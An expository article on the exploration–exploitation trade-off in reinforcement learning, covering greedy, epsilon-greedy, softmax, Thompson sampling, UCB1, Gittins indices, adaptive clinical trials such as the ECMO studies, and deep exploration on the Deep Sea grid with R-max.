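# Exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning, and the higher-level control of exploration

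## The choice between trying something new and repeating what works

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct move. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score in future. Programs have learned to play backgammon and Go and to control robots this way, and developers now train language models with the same family of methods.

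The agent is the learning system, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent observes a state, which is the situation it is in (such as a board position, or a robot's location and battery charge), and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is a run of steps with a definite end, such as a finished game, after which the agent starts afresh. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems, a neural network usually computes these probabilities.

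Rewards often come late. Most chess moves earn nothing by themselves, and only the last one wins. So the agent aims at the sum of its future rewards, usually with distant ones marked down:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. The value of a state or an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from it.

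The agent has to estimate values from experience, and its own choices determine what experience it gets. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on present knowledge. Exploration means taking an action for what it may teach, although another action looks better now. An agent that only exploits may never discover that its favourite action is second-rate, and one that only explores never profits from what it has found out. The usual yardstick for the cost is regret, the reward lost so far compared with always having taken the best action. If the best action pays μ* on average and the action chosen at step t pays μ(t), then after T choices

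regret = Tμ* − [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T)].

### A learner that gives up too early

The simplest setting is a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards, where a choice does not change later situations. (The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit".) Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and both otherwise give nothing. The learner does not know these probabilities and follows a greedy rule. It tries each option once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far, flipping a coin when the averages are equal.

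| First try of A | First try of B | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays | fails | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | A for ever |
| fails | pays | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | B for ever |
| pays | pays | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | a tie; the learner may settle on either |
| fails | fails | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | a tie until one option pays, then that one for ever |

In the top row, A's record contains a success, so its average can fall towards 0.5 but never reach zero, however often A fails later. B's average is exactly zero and can change only if the learner takes B again, which the greedy rule does not allow. The learner therefore repeats the worse option forever, and more data does not help because all of it is about A. The learner loses 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 per choice on average, which adds up to 100 after a thousand choices and 100,000 after a million.

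This happens to one learner in five straight away. The bottom row adds more cases, because A gives the first reward there about 45% of the time. That brings the total to 29%, not counting the unlucky cases in the third row. Losses vary widely around the average, and three learners in ten lose nothing after their single try of A. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes this pattern as typical of greedy choice, with a loss that grows in proportion to time and has a large variance.

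Trying each option several times at the start makes the accident rarer but still possible. With five tries each, the chance that B fails all five times while A succeeds at least once is about 1%, and learners in that situation are as stuck as before. *Garbage In, Reward Out* (2018) proves a bound of this form for a related learner, which estimates each option's value by resampling that option's past rewards. More initial tries reduce the loss, but it still grows with every round.

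*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes the greedy rule's failure to partial feedback. The learner stops getting evidence about an option once it stops choosing it. If it could see the reward from both options in every round, the greedy rule would work well, because B's average would correct itself even if the learner never chose B.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, turned this into an exact condition for problems with a finite list of possible payoffs. The condition depends on whether the problem has a decoy, which is an alternative set of payoffs in which the wrong option pays the same as it does in reality but is the best one. In the example, a world where A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.4 is a decoy, and a learner that takes only A can never tell whether it is in that world or the real one. The greedy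 rule succeeds if there is no decoy, but otherwise it has some chance, possibly very small, of taking the wrong option forever. If the learner knew beforehand that the two averages add up to 1.1, for instance, there would be no decoy, because learning that A pays 0.5 would reveal that B pays 0.6 without another try of B. Almost any sensible rule also succeeds on problems without a decoy, so the greedy rule's success on them is little reason to prefer it.

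The case for greedy choice is stronger when there are very many options. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) found that the greedy rule then gets a kind of free exploration and performs well in simulation. With hundreds of options, several are nearly as good as the best, so wrongly discarding one of them loses little reward.

People also avoid exploration for practical reasons. Slivkins and colleagues note that it burdens the user who gets the experimental choice while benefiting later users, that it complicates the engineering, and that a shopping site cannot force its customers to try an unreviewed product.

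### Three simple remedies

Epsilon-greedy choice is the crudest way to add exploration. With probability 1 − ε, the learner takes the option that looks best, and with probability ε it picks one of all k options at random. Because the random pick can also land on the best-looking option, that option's total probability is 1 − ε + ε/k, and every other option has probability ε/k.

With ε = 0.1 and two options, each option has at least a 5% chance of being chosen in every round. This eventually breaks the lock-in, because the learner keeps gathering evidence about B. It may take a while, since estimating B's average to within about 0.05 requires some 100 tries, which random choice alone provides in about 2,000 rounds. Once the averages have settled in the right order, the learner still takes A in 5% of rounds and loses 0.1 each time, for an average loss of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per choice. This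 is a twentieth of what the stuck learner loses, but it stays constant because the learner keeps testing A at the same rate even after learning that B is better. Over a million choices, the loss comes to about 5,000.

A learner can explore less over time by shrinking ε, the probability that it picks an option at random. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyses a schedule in which ε falls roughly as 1 over the cube root of the number of rounds, which brings the average loss per choice to zero in the long run. The practical benefit is less clear. In *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, Kuleshov and Precup (2014) kept ε fixed in their experiments because an earlier empirical study had found no practical advantage in shrinking it. If the payoffs drift over time, a learner that has stopped exploring will also miss the change.

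Softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann exploration, replaces the all-or-nothing coin with a graded preference. If Q(i) is the average reward of option i so far, then

probability of option i = exp(Q(i)/τ) / [exp(Q(1)/τ) + … + exp(Q(k)/τ)].

In softmax exploration, the temperature τ (tau) sets how random the choice is. As τ approaches zero, the choice becomes greedy, and as τ grows without limit, it becomes uniformly random. Unlike epsilon-greedy, softmax picks a terrible option less often than a slightly inferior one.

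Yet the right temperature is hard to find, even in the two-option example. At τ = 0.02, a learner with correct averages chooses A in only 0.7% of rounds, so it loses little reward. But after the unlucky start, with A's average near 0.5 and B's at zero, it would try B about once in 70 billion choices, so in practice it is as stuck as the greedy learner. At τ = 0.1, it would try B about once in 150 choices and could recover. However, with correct averages it would still choose A 27% of the time, losing on average more than five times as much reward per round as epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1.

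The formula uses only each option's average, so an average of zero from one try counts the same as an average of zero from a thousand. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, proved that with any temperature schedule that moves in only one direction, the rule either takes inferior options too often or risks committing to one too early. Their fix adds random noise to each option's average, with less noise the more often the learner has tried that option.

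Such theorems concern worst cases and long runs, so they are not a reason to reject the simple rules altogether. In Kuleshov and Precup's experiments, epsilon-greedy and softmax beat algorithms with much better guarantees in most settings.

The third remedy suits agents that keep no table of averages. Many modern agents adjust the policy directly: after each batch of experience, training nudges the network so that actions which led to high reward become more probable. Left alone, this process can drive one action's probability to nearly 1 before the agent has properly tried the others. To hold it back, designers reward the policy for staying spread out. The measure of spread is policy entropy,

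H = −[p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ],

where the p's are the probabilities of the k actions in the current state. For two actions at 50% each, H is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). At 90% and 10% it is 0.33, and for a policy that always does the same thing it is zero. The agent then maximises r + βH instead of the reward r alone, and the weight β (beta) sets how much the spread is worth.

Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this bonus in an agent that learned Atari games and simulated robot control. They reported that it improved exploration by discouraging the agent from settling early on poor, fixed behaviour, and they credited the idea to Williams and Peng (1991). The bonus is still standard, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as optional in PPO, a common algorithm for training policies,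 and as part of the main objective in SAC, another such algorithm.

In the two-option example, the policy that maximises average reward plus β times entropy is the softmax rule with temperature β, applied to the true averages. A fixed entropy bonus therefore causes the same permanent loss of reward as a fixed softmax temperature, which is one reason to reduce β during training.

The entropy bonus may not work by increasing exploration. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) tested it on a five-by-five grid with a smaller reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They used full knowledge of the grid to compute the direction of each policy update exactly, so the agent didn't need to gather experience. Without the bonus, about 25% of random starting points still led to the policy that walks to the smaller reward. With a bonus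 that faded during training, none did. Since the updates already took every outcome into account, the bonus cannot have helped by bringing in new information. In their explanation, the objective is flat around the inferior policy, a valley of bad policies separates it from the better one, and the bonus reshapes the objective so that small steps lead out. In ordinary training, where the agent depends on its own samples, the bonus presumably helps both by increasing exploration and by reshaping the objective, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

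### How much, how, when, and at which level

The settings ε, τ and β all control how much an agent explores. How it explores is a separate choice. It can pick at random, favour options with good averages, or seek out whatever it has seen least. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) add the question of when to explore. This question hardly arises in bandit problems, but it matters once an agent can take its exploratory steps one at a time or in one long stretch. The fourth question is which level of the system makes these decisions.

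In ε-greedy exploration, a programmer picks ε, the probability that a random draw overrides the greedy rule, whatever the agent's situation or past results. This is already a small hierarchy, because one process can override another. A higher-level controller is a more capable version of the overriding process. It sits above the policy that chooses actions and sets how much, when or where that policy explores, or overrides it. It may be a fixed rule, a person, or a second learner with its own measure of success.

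Such a controller can force exploration by preventing the greedy learner from dropping any option before trying it 100 times. The forced tries of A lose 10 units of reward in total, once, and the averages then rank the options correctly about nine times in ten. With 400 tries of each, the ranking is correct more than 99 times in a hundred, but the loss rises to 40. Whether the added accuracy justifies the loss depends on how many choices remain, so the controller must decide how much exploration to force. If it learns by trial and error, as the one used by Pîslar and colleagues does, it faces the same exploration-exploitation dilemma in making that decision.

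The controller can also forbid an action. If there are only two actions, forbidding one forces the agent to take the other, but if there are ten, the policy still chooses among the remaining nine. A ban can increase exploration by blocking a well-rewarded habit, which pushes the agent to try less familiar actions. It can also limit exploration by blocking an action that should not be tried even once because it might wreck the machine.

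A separate level for controlling exploration is not logically necessary. Control engineers met the same problem early, in machines whose characteristics nobody knew in advance. A. A. Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960) called it dual control because each command has to both steer the machine and reveal how it responds. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), Feldbaum described a single device that combines trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with directive actions that bring the machine to the required state.

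In principle, dynamic programming can find the best balance between exploring and exploiting. Given prior probabilities for the unknown quantities, it works backwards from the last step to find the best action for every possible state of knowledge, taking the value of new information into account. It therefore needs no exploration rate ε and no separate rule to override its choices. But the calculation quickly becomes too large. With only two options and a thousand choices, the record of successes and failures can take about 42 billion forms, and a robot or a video game has far more. Engineers therefore use approximations, and one of these is to add a separate rule or controller for exploration.

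## Two treatments with unknown success rates: the bandit problem

Suppose doctors have two treatments for the same illness, do not know which works better, and must treat patients as they arrive. Patients who get the worse treatment have a lower chance of recovery, but their results help doctors treat others. This is a bandit problem with two options. In 1933, William R. Thompson of Yale University proposed giving each treatment a share of patients equal to the probability, based on the results so far, that it is the better one. This shifts patients gradually, whereas the obvious approach was to treat both options alike up to a certain point and then reject one entirely.

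Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, justified this share by balancing two risks. Let P be the probability that treatment 1 is better. If a share P of patients gets treatment 1, the risk of wrongly giving treatment 1 is P(1 − P), and the risk of wrongly giving treatment 2 is the same, so the total is 2P(1 − P). At P = 0.8, the next patient has a 32% chance of getting the worse treatment, compared with 50% under a coin toss and 20% under the greedy choice, which is to give the treatment more likely to be better. Thompson's share therefore adds 12 percentage points of risk for the next patient compared with the greedy choice, but it lets doctors keep learning about the other treatment.

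Calculating P by hand was laborious, so Thompson built a machine from the lid of a cardboard box and some ball bearings, some of them dulled in copper sulphate. The box held one white ball for every past use of treatment 1 and one black ball for every past use of treatment 2, plus an extra ball of each colour. He shook the box, let the balls line up and read them from left to right. If treatment 1 had failed r times and treatment 2 r′ times, treatment 1 won when r + 1 white balls appeared before r′ + 1 black ones. A treatment with fewer failures needs fewer balls to win, so it wins more often, and Thompson proved that its chance of winning is exactly P.

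Thompson then tried the box on imaginary patients with chosen failure rates. When one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time, the worse one got between 5 and 9 of 40 patients in each of four runs. With failure rates of 75% and 50%, it got 23 of 100 patients in one run and 14 in another. These are very few runs, but the worse treatment got less than a quarter of the patients in every one of Thompson's experiments.

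### Thompson sampling in numbers

A computer can replace the box with two random draws. The learner describes its belief about each treatment's success rate θ by a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose height is proportional to

θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1).

The curve's average is α/(α + β), and it narrows as α + β grows. Beta(1, 1) is flat, which suits a treatment nobody has tried. For each patient, the learner then takes three steps:

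1. Draw one random success rate from each treatment's Beta distribution.
2. Give the patient the treatment with the higher draw.
3. Add 1 to that treatment's α if it succeeds, or 1 to its β if it fails.

Suppose treatment A has a true success rate of 0.5 and treatment B has 0.6, and the trial begins with a success for A and a failure for B. A greedy learner would then get stuck on A.

| Patient | Treatment and result | Belief about A | Belief about B | Chance that the next patient gets B |
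|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 |
| 1 | A succeeds | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 1/3 |
| 2 | B fails | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | 1/6 |
| 3 | A fails | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(1, 2) | 3/10 |
| 4 | B succeeds | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(2, 2) | 1/2 |

The last column is also the probability that B is better, given the record, so choosing by the draws follows Thompson's rule without anyone calculating P. After patient 2, the greedy learner would never return to B, but Thompson sampling soon does, even if the next few patients all get A. As A's record grows, its draws settle near 0.5, while a quarter of the area under B's Beta(1, 2) curve still lies above 0.5. B's chance of being chosen therefore levels off at about 25% per patient until someone gets B.

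Thompson sampling also avoids pointless tests. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares three actions. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. Thompson sampling picks the first about 82% of the time, the third about 18%, and the second practically never. When epsilon-greedy picks at random, it chooses the second as often as the third, although 1,000 tries have already shown that the second is worse than the first.

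Researchers largely ignored the method for decades and rediscovered it several times. By 2017, its users included Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe, according to Russo and colleagues. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that, even in the worst case, the method's expected regret over T choices among k options grows no faster than a constant times √(kT ln T), so the average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as T grows. The method also extends to tasks with many steps, where the agent draws a guess about its whole environment and acts on it.

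### Optimism as a reason to try things

Thompson sampling leaves exploration to chance. UCB1 calculates when to explore, and apart from ties it involves no randomness. (UCB stands for upper confidence bound.) Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced it for rewards between 0 and 1. The learner tries each option once, and from then on takes the option with the highest index:

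index = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n).

Here t is the total number of choices so far, n is the number of times the learner has chosen this option, and ln is the natural logarithm. The square root is a margin of error. For a given number of tries, the chance that an option's true average lies above its index is at most 1 in t⁴, which is 1 in 10,000 after ten choices.

Suppose that after 100 choices, A has an average of 0.50 from 80 tries and B has an average of 0.45 from 20. A's index is 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84 and B's is 0.45 + 0.68 = 1.13, so the learner chooses B, although A has the higher average. If B is good, the learner earns more by choosing it. If B is poor, its average stays low while its margin shrinks, and the learner soon returns to A. A pessimistic learner that subtracted the margin would avoid B because B had been tried less, and would never collect the results that could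 correct a low estimate.

The margin of a neglected option also grows slowly, because ln t keeps increasing while n stays the same. After the unlucky start, UCB1 tries B again by the seventh choice, even if A has succeeded every time.

Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1 chooses a given inferior option at most 8 ln T / Δ² plus about 4 times on average, where Δ is the gap between that option's average reward and the best option's. In their experiments, a variant that adjusts the margin to the observed variance performed better, but they could not prove a bound for it. They also tested epsilon-greedy with ε falling in proportion to 1/t. This rule was nearly always the best when its constant was tuned to each problem, but it deteriorated quickly when badly tuned, and no single setting worked well on all seven problems. The UCB1 variant performed nearly as well without such tuning, which is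 useful when the problem cannot be run many times beforehand.

### The least exploration that will do

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, established how much exploration no good rule can avoid. For two options with success rates p (the worse) and q (the better), the expected number of tries of the worse one must eventually reach at least

ln T / D, where D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

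D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how fast results from an option with success rate p reveal that its rate is not q. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6,

D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.0912 + 0.1116 = 0.0204,

and 1/0.0204 is about 49. The learner therefore needs about 49 ln T tries of A.

The reason is that A's success rate could be slightly higher than B's 0.6. Dropping A would then lose a number of successes proportional to T, so a good learner can make that mistake only about once in T runs. Before dropping A, it needs results that are roughly T times more likely if A's success rate is 0.5 than if it is 0.6. Each try of A multiplies this ratio by about 1.02 on average, so reaching T takes about 49 ln T tries.

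| Tries of the worse option, A | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lai–Robbins lower bound, 49 ln T | about 450 | about 680 |
| Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, once its averages are in the right order | 500 | 50,000 |
| Most that UCB1's guarantee allows | about 7,400 | about 11,000 |

At ten thousand choices, epsilon-greedy is close to the bound, and UCB1's guarantee is so loose that it is almost useless. At a million, epsilon-greedy tries A more than 70 times as often as the bound requires. The bound rises by only about 230 tries of A between ten thousand choices and a million.

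The bound is asymptotic, so it describes growth as T becomes very large and need not hold at any particular T. With success rates of 0.50 and 0.51, the formula gives 5,000 ln T, or about 46,000 tries of the worse option in the first 10,000 choices, which is impossible. The bound also applies only to rules whose regret, whatever the success rates, grows more slowly than any power of T. Without that condition, the rule "always take B" would fall below the bound here, even though it does badly whenever A is better.

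Herbert Robbins had earlier proposed a rule that resembles a higher-level controller. The learner tries A at certain times fixed in advance and B at others, with these forced trials becoming ever rarer, and otherwise takes the option with the better average. This eventually brings the average loss per choice to zero. But as Lai and Robbins point out, the best schedule for the forced trials depends on the unknown success rates. Their rule therefore uses the data to decide when to try each option. It compares the current leader's average with an upper confidence bound for each rival in turn, and tries the rival if its bound is at least as high. This rule attains the lower bound in the long run.

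### The Gittins index

A loss adds the same amount to regret whether it occurs today or in ten years. In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins published an exactly optimal solution for the case where later rewards count for less and the learner starts with a prior probability distribution for each unknown success rate. It maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards over an unlimited future.

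The method gives each option a number that depends only on that option's own record, and the learner always takes the option with the highest number. To find it, imagine taking the option for a while and stopping whenever its results become discouraging. The Gittins index is the highest value that any such stopping plan can achieve for

expected discounted reward until stopping / expected discounted number of tries until stopping.

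This exceeds the plain average because the learner can abandon a treatment that fails and keep one that succeeds. For example, an untried treatment with a flat prior has an expected success rate of 0.5, which rises to 2/3 after one success. One plan is to try it once, stop if it fails, and keep it for ever if it succeeds. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5 and the expected discounted number of tries is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, a ratio of 0.64. The best plan raises this ratio to about 0.70, so the untried treatment is worth choosing over one known to succeed 65% of the time.

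Gittins's theorem allows the learner to treat each option separately, so over a thousand choices it has about half a million possible records to consider per option, instead of 42 billion joint ones. The theorem requires strict assumptions. The discount must be the same at every step, the learner must take exactly one option at a time, and results from one option must carry no information about another. An option must also stay unchanged while the learner is not using it. This last condition fails if a disease becomes resistant to one drug while doctors use another, or if a website's visitors change with the season.

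An optimal discounted learner may also settle permanently on the wrong option. With γ = 0.9, suppose the learner knows that A succeeds half the time and knows nothing about B. Two initial failures push B's index below 0.5, and the learner never tries B again. If B's true success rate is 0.6, this happens to at least 16% of learners. Their regret then grows forever, even though each acted optimally for someone who cares mainly about the next ten or twenty patients. The right amount of exploration therefore depends on how far ahead the learner is supposed to look, and the choice of γ determines much of it.

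### When the success rates change

UCB1 gives old results the same weight as new ones. Suppose a learner has taken B 9,500 times with an average of 0.6, and B's success rate then drops to 0.3. B's lifetime average needs another 4,750 tries to sink to 0.5. Sliding-window UCB, which Aurélien Garivier and Éric Moulines analysed, forgets on purpose. It calculates each option's average and margin from the last τ choices only:

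index = average within the window + B√(ξ ln(min(t, τ)) / n).

In this formula, B is the upper limit of the rewards, ξ (xi) is a constant that sets how strongly the learner explores, and n is the number of times the learner took the option within the window. If the learner hasn't taken an option within the window, n is 0 and the margin is unlimited, so the learner has to try that option again. According to *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015), this method had much lower regret than unmodified UCB1 in tests with changing rewards. It also did slightly better than a related method that gradually gives old results less weight.

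Forgetting old results wastes choices if the success rates don't change. With a window of 1,000 and the same margin as UCB1 (a reward limit of 1 and ξ = 2), a learner facing steady rates of 0.5 and 0.6 would keep choosing the worse option about a quarter of the time, five times as often as epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. A smaller ξ or a longer window reduces this waste, but a longer window also delays the response to a real change. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, uses a sliding-window bandit as a controller above its policy to choose among exploration settings, whose usefulness changes as the agent learns.

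### Twelve newborns in Michigan

In 1985, Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan used adaptive allocation to study extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and pumps it back. The patients were newborns with respiratory failure who were likely to die under conventional treatment. The team believed ECMO worked and wanted a randomised trial that would give few infants the treatment it expected to fail.

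The trial used a rule called randomised play-the-winner. An urn starts with one ball for each treatment. For each infant, the doctors draw a ball, give the infant the matching treatment and put the ball back. If the infant survives, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, they add a ball for the other treatment.

The first infant drew ECMO and survived, which left two balls for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. The second drew conventional treatment and died, so the ratio became three to one. The next ten all drew ECMO and survived. If every infant on ECMO survives, the chance of drawing ECMO ten times in a row from that point is 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 12/13 = 3/13, or 23%, so the run was not very surprising. The trial ended with eleven survivors on ECMO and one death under conventional treatment.

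Critics objected that a single infant cannot show how conventional treatment performs, since that child may have been unusually ill. If the treatments were equally good and one of the twelve infants was going to die anyway, there would be a one in twelve chance that this was the only infant given conventional treatment. That is about 8%, above the 5% threshold for statistical significance that medical researchers commonly use. If two treatments have similar variability, splitting twelve patients eleven to one gives a less precise estimate of the difference between them than splitting four patients evenly.

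Pearl O'Rourke's team in Boston followed with a larger trial, published in 1989. Each infant had an equal chance of getting either treatment until four infants in one group had died, and the team then gave all later infants the other treatment. In the first phase, all nine infants on ECMO survived, against six of ten on conventional treatment. The team then gave ECMO to 20 more. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* reports that 28 of the 29 infants on ECMO survived overall. *Pediatric ECMO Research* notes that both trials caused controversy over how the doctors randomised the infants and obtained consent.

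The question was still open in the 1990s, so a British trial randomised 185 newborns, with equal chances, to conventional care or referral to an ECMO centre. About a third of those referred for ECMO died, compared with nearly 60% of those assigned to conventional care. A later Cochrane review, summarised in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, pooled four trials and found survival of 77% with ECMO and 44% without. *CESAR*, the protocol for a later British trial in adults, treated the benefit for newborns as proven.

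The 1985 rule had therefore favoured the right treatment, and it probably saved lives within the trial. But the trial's evidence was too weak to settle which treatment was better, and about a hundred more infants received conventional treatment in the two later trials. Nobody can know whether a more even trial in 1985 would have convinced doctors sooner. Still, an allocation rule can succeed by its own measure and leave much of the exploration to later trials.

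### Should trials adapt today?

Statisticians now call any scheme response-adaptive randomisation if it changes a patient's chances of getting each treatment based on earlier patients' results. *Efficient Doubly Adaptive Biased Coin Designs for Multiple Treatments* (2026) argues that this makes patients more likely to get the better treatment and makes trials more efficient. With only two treatments, however, these benefits conflict.

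William Rosenberger and colleagues worked out the allocation that minimises failures for a given precision in comparing two treatments. It divides patients in the ratio √p to √q, where p and q are the treatments' success rates. If those rates are 0.5 and 0.6, 52.3% of patients get the better treatment, which in a trial of 200 prevents about half a failure compared with an even split. Thompson sampling would give many more patients the better treatment and prevent more failures, but the comparison would be less precise.

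The value of a more precise comparison depends on how many patients will be treated after the trial. Suppose 200 people take part and 100,000 later patients get whichever treatment wins. Giving A to half the participants leads to 10 more failures than giving B to all of them, while choosing A by mistake for everyone afterwards would lead to 10,000 more. The even split therefore makes up for its extra failures if it raises the chance of a correct choice by a tenth of a percentage point. For a rare disease, the participants may be a large part of all the patients there will ever be, so the case for adapting the allocation during the trial is much stronger.

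Adaptation can also make equally effective treatments look different. Suppose A and B work equally well. The first 100 patients are severely ill, 40% of them recover, and the trial splits them evenly. The next 100 are healthier, 60% recover, and by then the rule assigns 80 of them to B. A ends with 32 recoveries out of 70 (46%) and B with 68 out of 130 (52%), only because B got more of the healthier patients. *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials* (2025) lists this drift over time among the complications that designers must handle. Early bad luck can also cause errors, because a treatment that starts badly gets fewer later patients to correct its average. Standard analyses can therefore mislead, and *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (2026) reviews the statistical methods for these trials.

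For trials with two treatments, *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials* concludes that fixed allocation, or adaptation within fairly tight limits, may be preferable. The case for adapting is stronger when several treatments are compared with a common control group. Designers can then assign a fixed, relatively high share of patients to the control and use the results so far to allocate the rest among the experimental treatments. Moving patients away from a hopeless treatment provides more evidence about the remaining ones, which can benefit both patients and researchers.

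For trials that adapt, the same guide advises restricting the rule and starting with a burn-in, a period of fixed randomisation before adaptation begins. One restriction is a floor, such as a 20% minimum chance for each treatment. Another brings the probabilities closer together by taking their square roots and rescaling, which turns a 90:10 split into 75:25. Both work like the forced exploration of a higher-level controller, except that people set the limits before the first patient arrives. How long the burn-in should last is unsettled, and two papers from 2025, *A burn-in(g) question* and *Informed Burn-In Decisions in RAR*, deal only with that choice. *Bayesian Optimal Phase II design with optimised stopping boundaries and response-adaptive randomisation* (2025) adds Thompson's original rule, which is still a candidate, to an existing design for mid-stage drug trials. It checks how many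 patients get the better treatment and how often the trial detects a real difference, so that researchers can decide for each trial whether to use the rule.

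## When the reward lies many steps away: a grid-world test

In a bandit problem, trying an option once gives some evidence about it. In a maze or a video game, the agent may need twenty correct moves in a row before it learns anything about the reward, and methods that explore one action at a time can fail completely. Deep Sea is a small grid that isolates this difficulty. Ian Osband, who worked at Stanford and DeepMind, developed it with colleagues. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes it in bsuite, a set of short diagnostic tests for learning agents.

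The grid has N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, and at each step it drops one row and moves one column left or right. Moving left carries no penalty, and moving right carries a penalty of 0.01/N. An agent that moves right at every step receives a reward of 1 at the end, for a total of 0.99 after penalties. Every other route totals zero or less. The agent moves by pressing one of two buttons, and the button that moves it right is chosen at random for each cell, so the agent can't solve the grid by always pressing the same one.

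An agent that presses buttons at random moves right at every step with probability 2^−N, which is one episode in 1,024 at N = 10, one in 1,048,576 at N = 20, and one in about 1.1 quadrillion at N = 50. An agent that knows the layout can move right wherever it has learned which button does so, and guess elsewhere. It then needs only about N/2 episodes on average, or roughly ten at N = 20.

Epsilon-greedy does worse than random pressing. Until the agent finds the reward, it has received only a small penalty for moving right and none for moving left, so its greedy choice is left. With ε = 0.1, it moves right only 5% of the time in cells it knows. Once it knows the first five cells on the route, the chance of completing a 20-step run is 0.05⁵ × 0.5¹⁵, or about one in 100 billion. Softmax with a high temperature raises this to roughly one in a million at best, because it draws fresh noise at every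 step, so a lucky move doesn't make the next one more likely. Entropy bonuses don't solve this either. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) tested soft Q-learning, which builds such a bonus into the agent's value estimates, and found that it failed on large grids.

Rewarding the agent for immediate information is also not enough. After one visit to the first cell, the agent knows what both buttons do there, so if it moves right again, it loses a little reward and learns nothing at that step. But the move brings it closer to cells it has never seen. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, call exploration deep if it takes such later opportunities to learn into account. A deep explorer will accept a series of small losses to reach distant unseen cells, and it keeps to one plan long enough to get there.

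### Optimism about untried actions

One way to get deep exploration is to let the agent plan with a model that is too favourable. In R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, introduced, the agent works as follows:

1. It starts with a model in which every untried action leads to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward for ever.
2. It computes the best plan in this model and follows it.
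3. It records where each action leads and what it pays.
4. When it has tried an action often enough, it replaces the imaginary outcome with the observed one and plans again.

On Deep Sea, the agent plans a route through known cells to an untried button, however many steps away. Nothing in the grid is random, so it needs to try each button only once. At N = 20, the agent can reach 210 cells with two buttons each, and it tries at least one new button per episode until it finds the reward. It needs at most 420 episodes, even though it starts with no knowledge of the layout.

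Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof considers two cases. If the plan uses only known actions, it is close to the best plan in the real world too, because it beat alternatives that the model overrates. If the plan includes an unknown action, the agent learns something by following it. The agent therefore never has to decide whether to explore. An earlier algorithm, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's E³, made that decision explicitly, switching between a policy for exploring and a policy for exploiting. Brafman and Tennenholtz dropped the switch because they also wanted to cover games, where an opponent could disrupt the exploratory phase.

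The number of steps R-max needs grows polynomially with the number of states, as a fixed power rather than exponentially, but it can still be enormous. The formula for "often enough" includes the cube of 4 × states × planning steps × maximum reward / permitted error. With 400 states, 20 steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.01 per step, this comes to about 33 quintillion tries of each action. Anyone using R-max in practice would pick a far smaller number and give up the guarantee.

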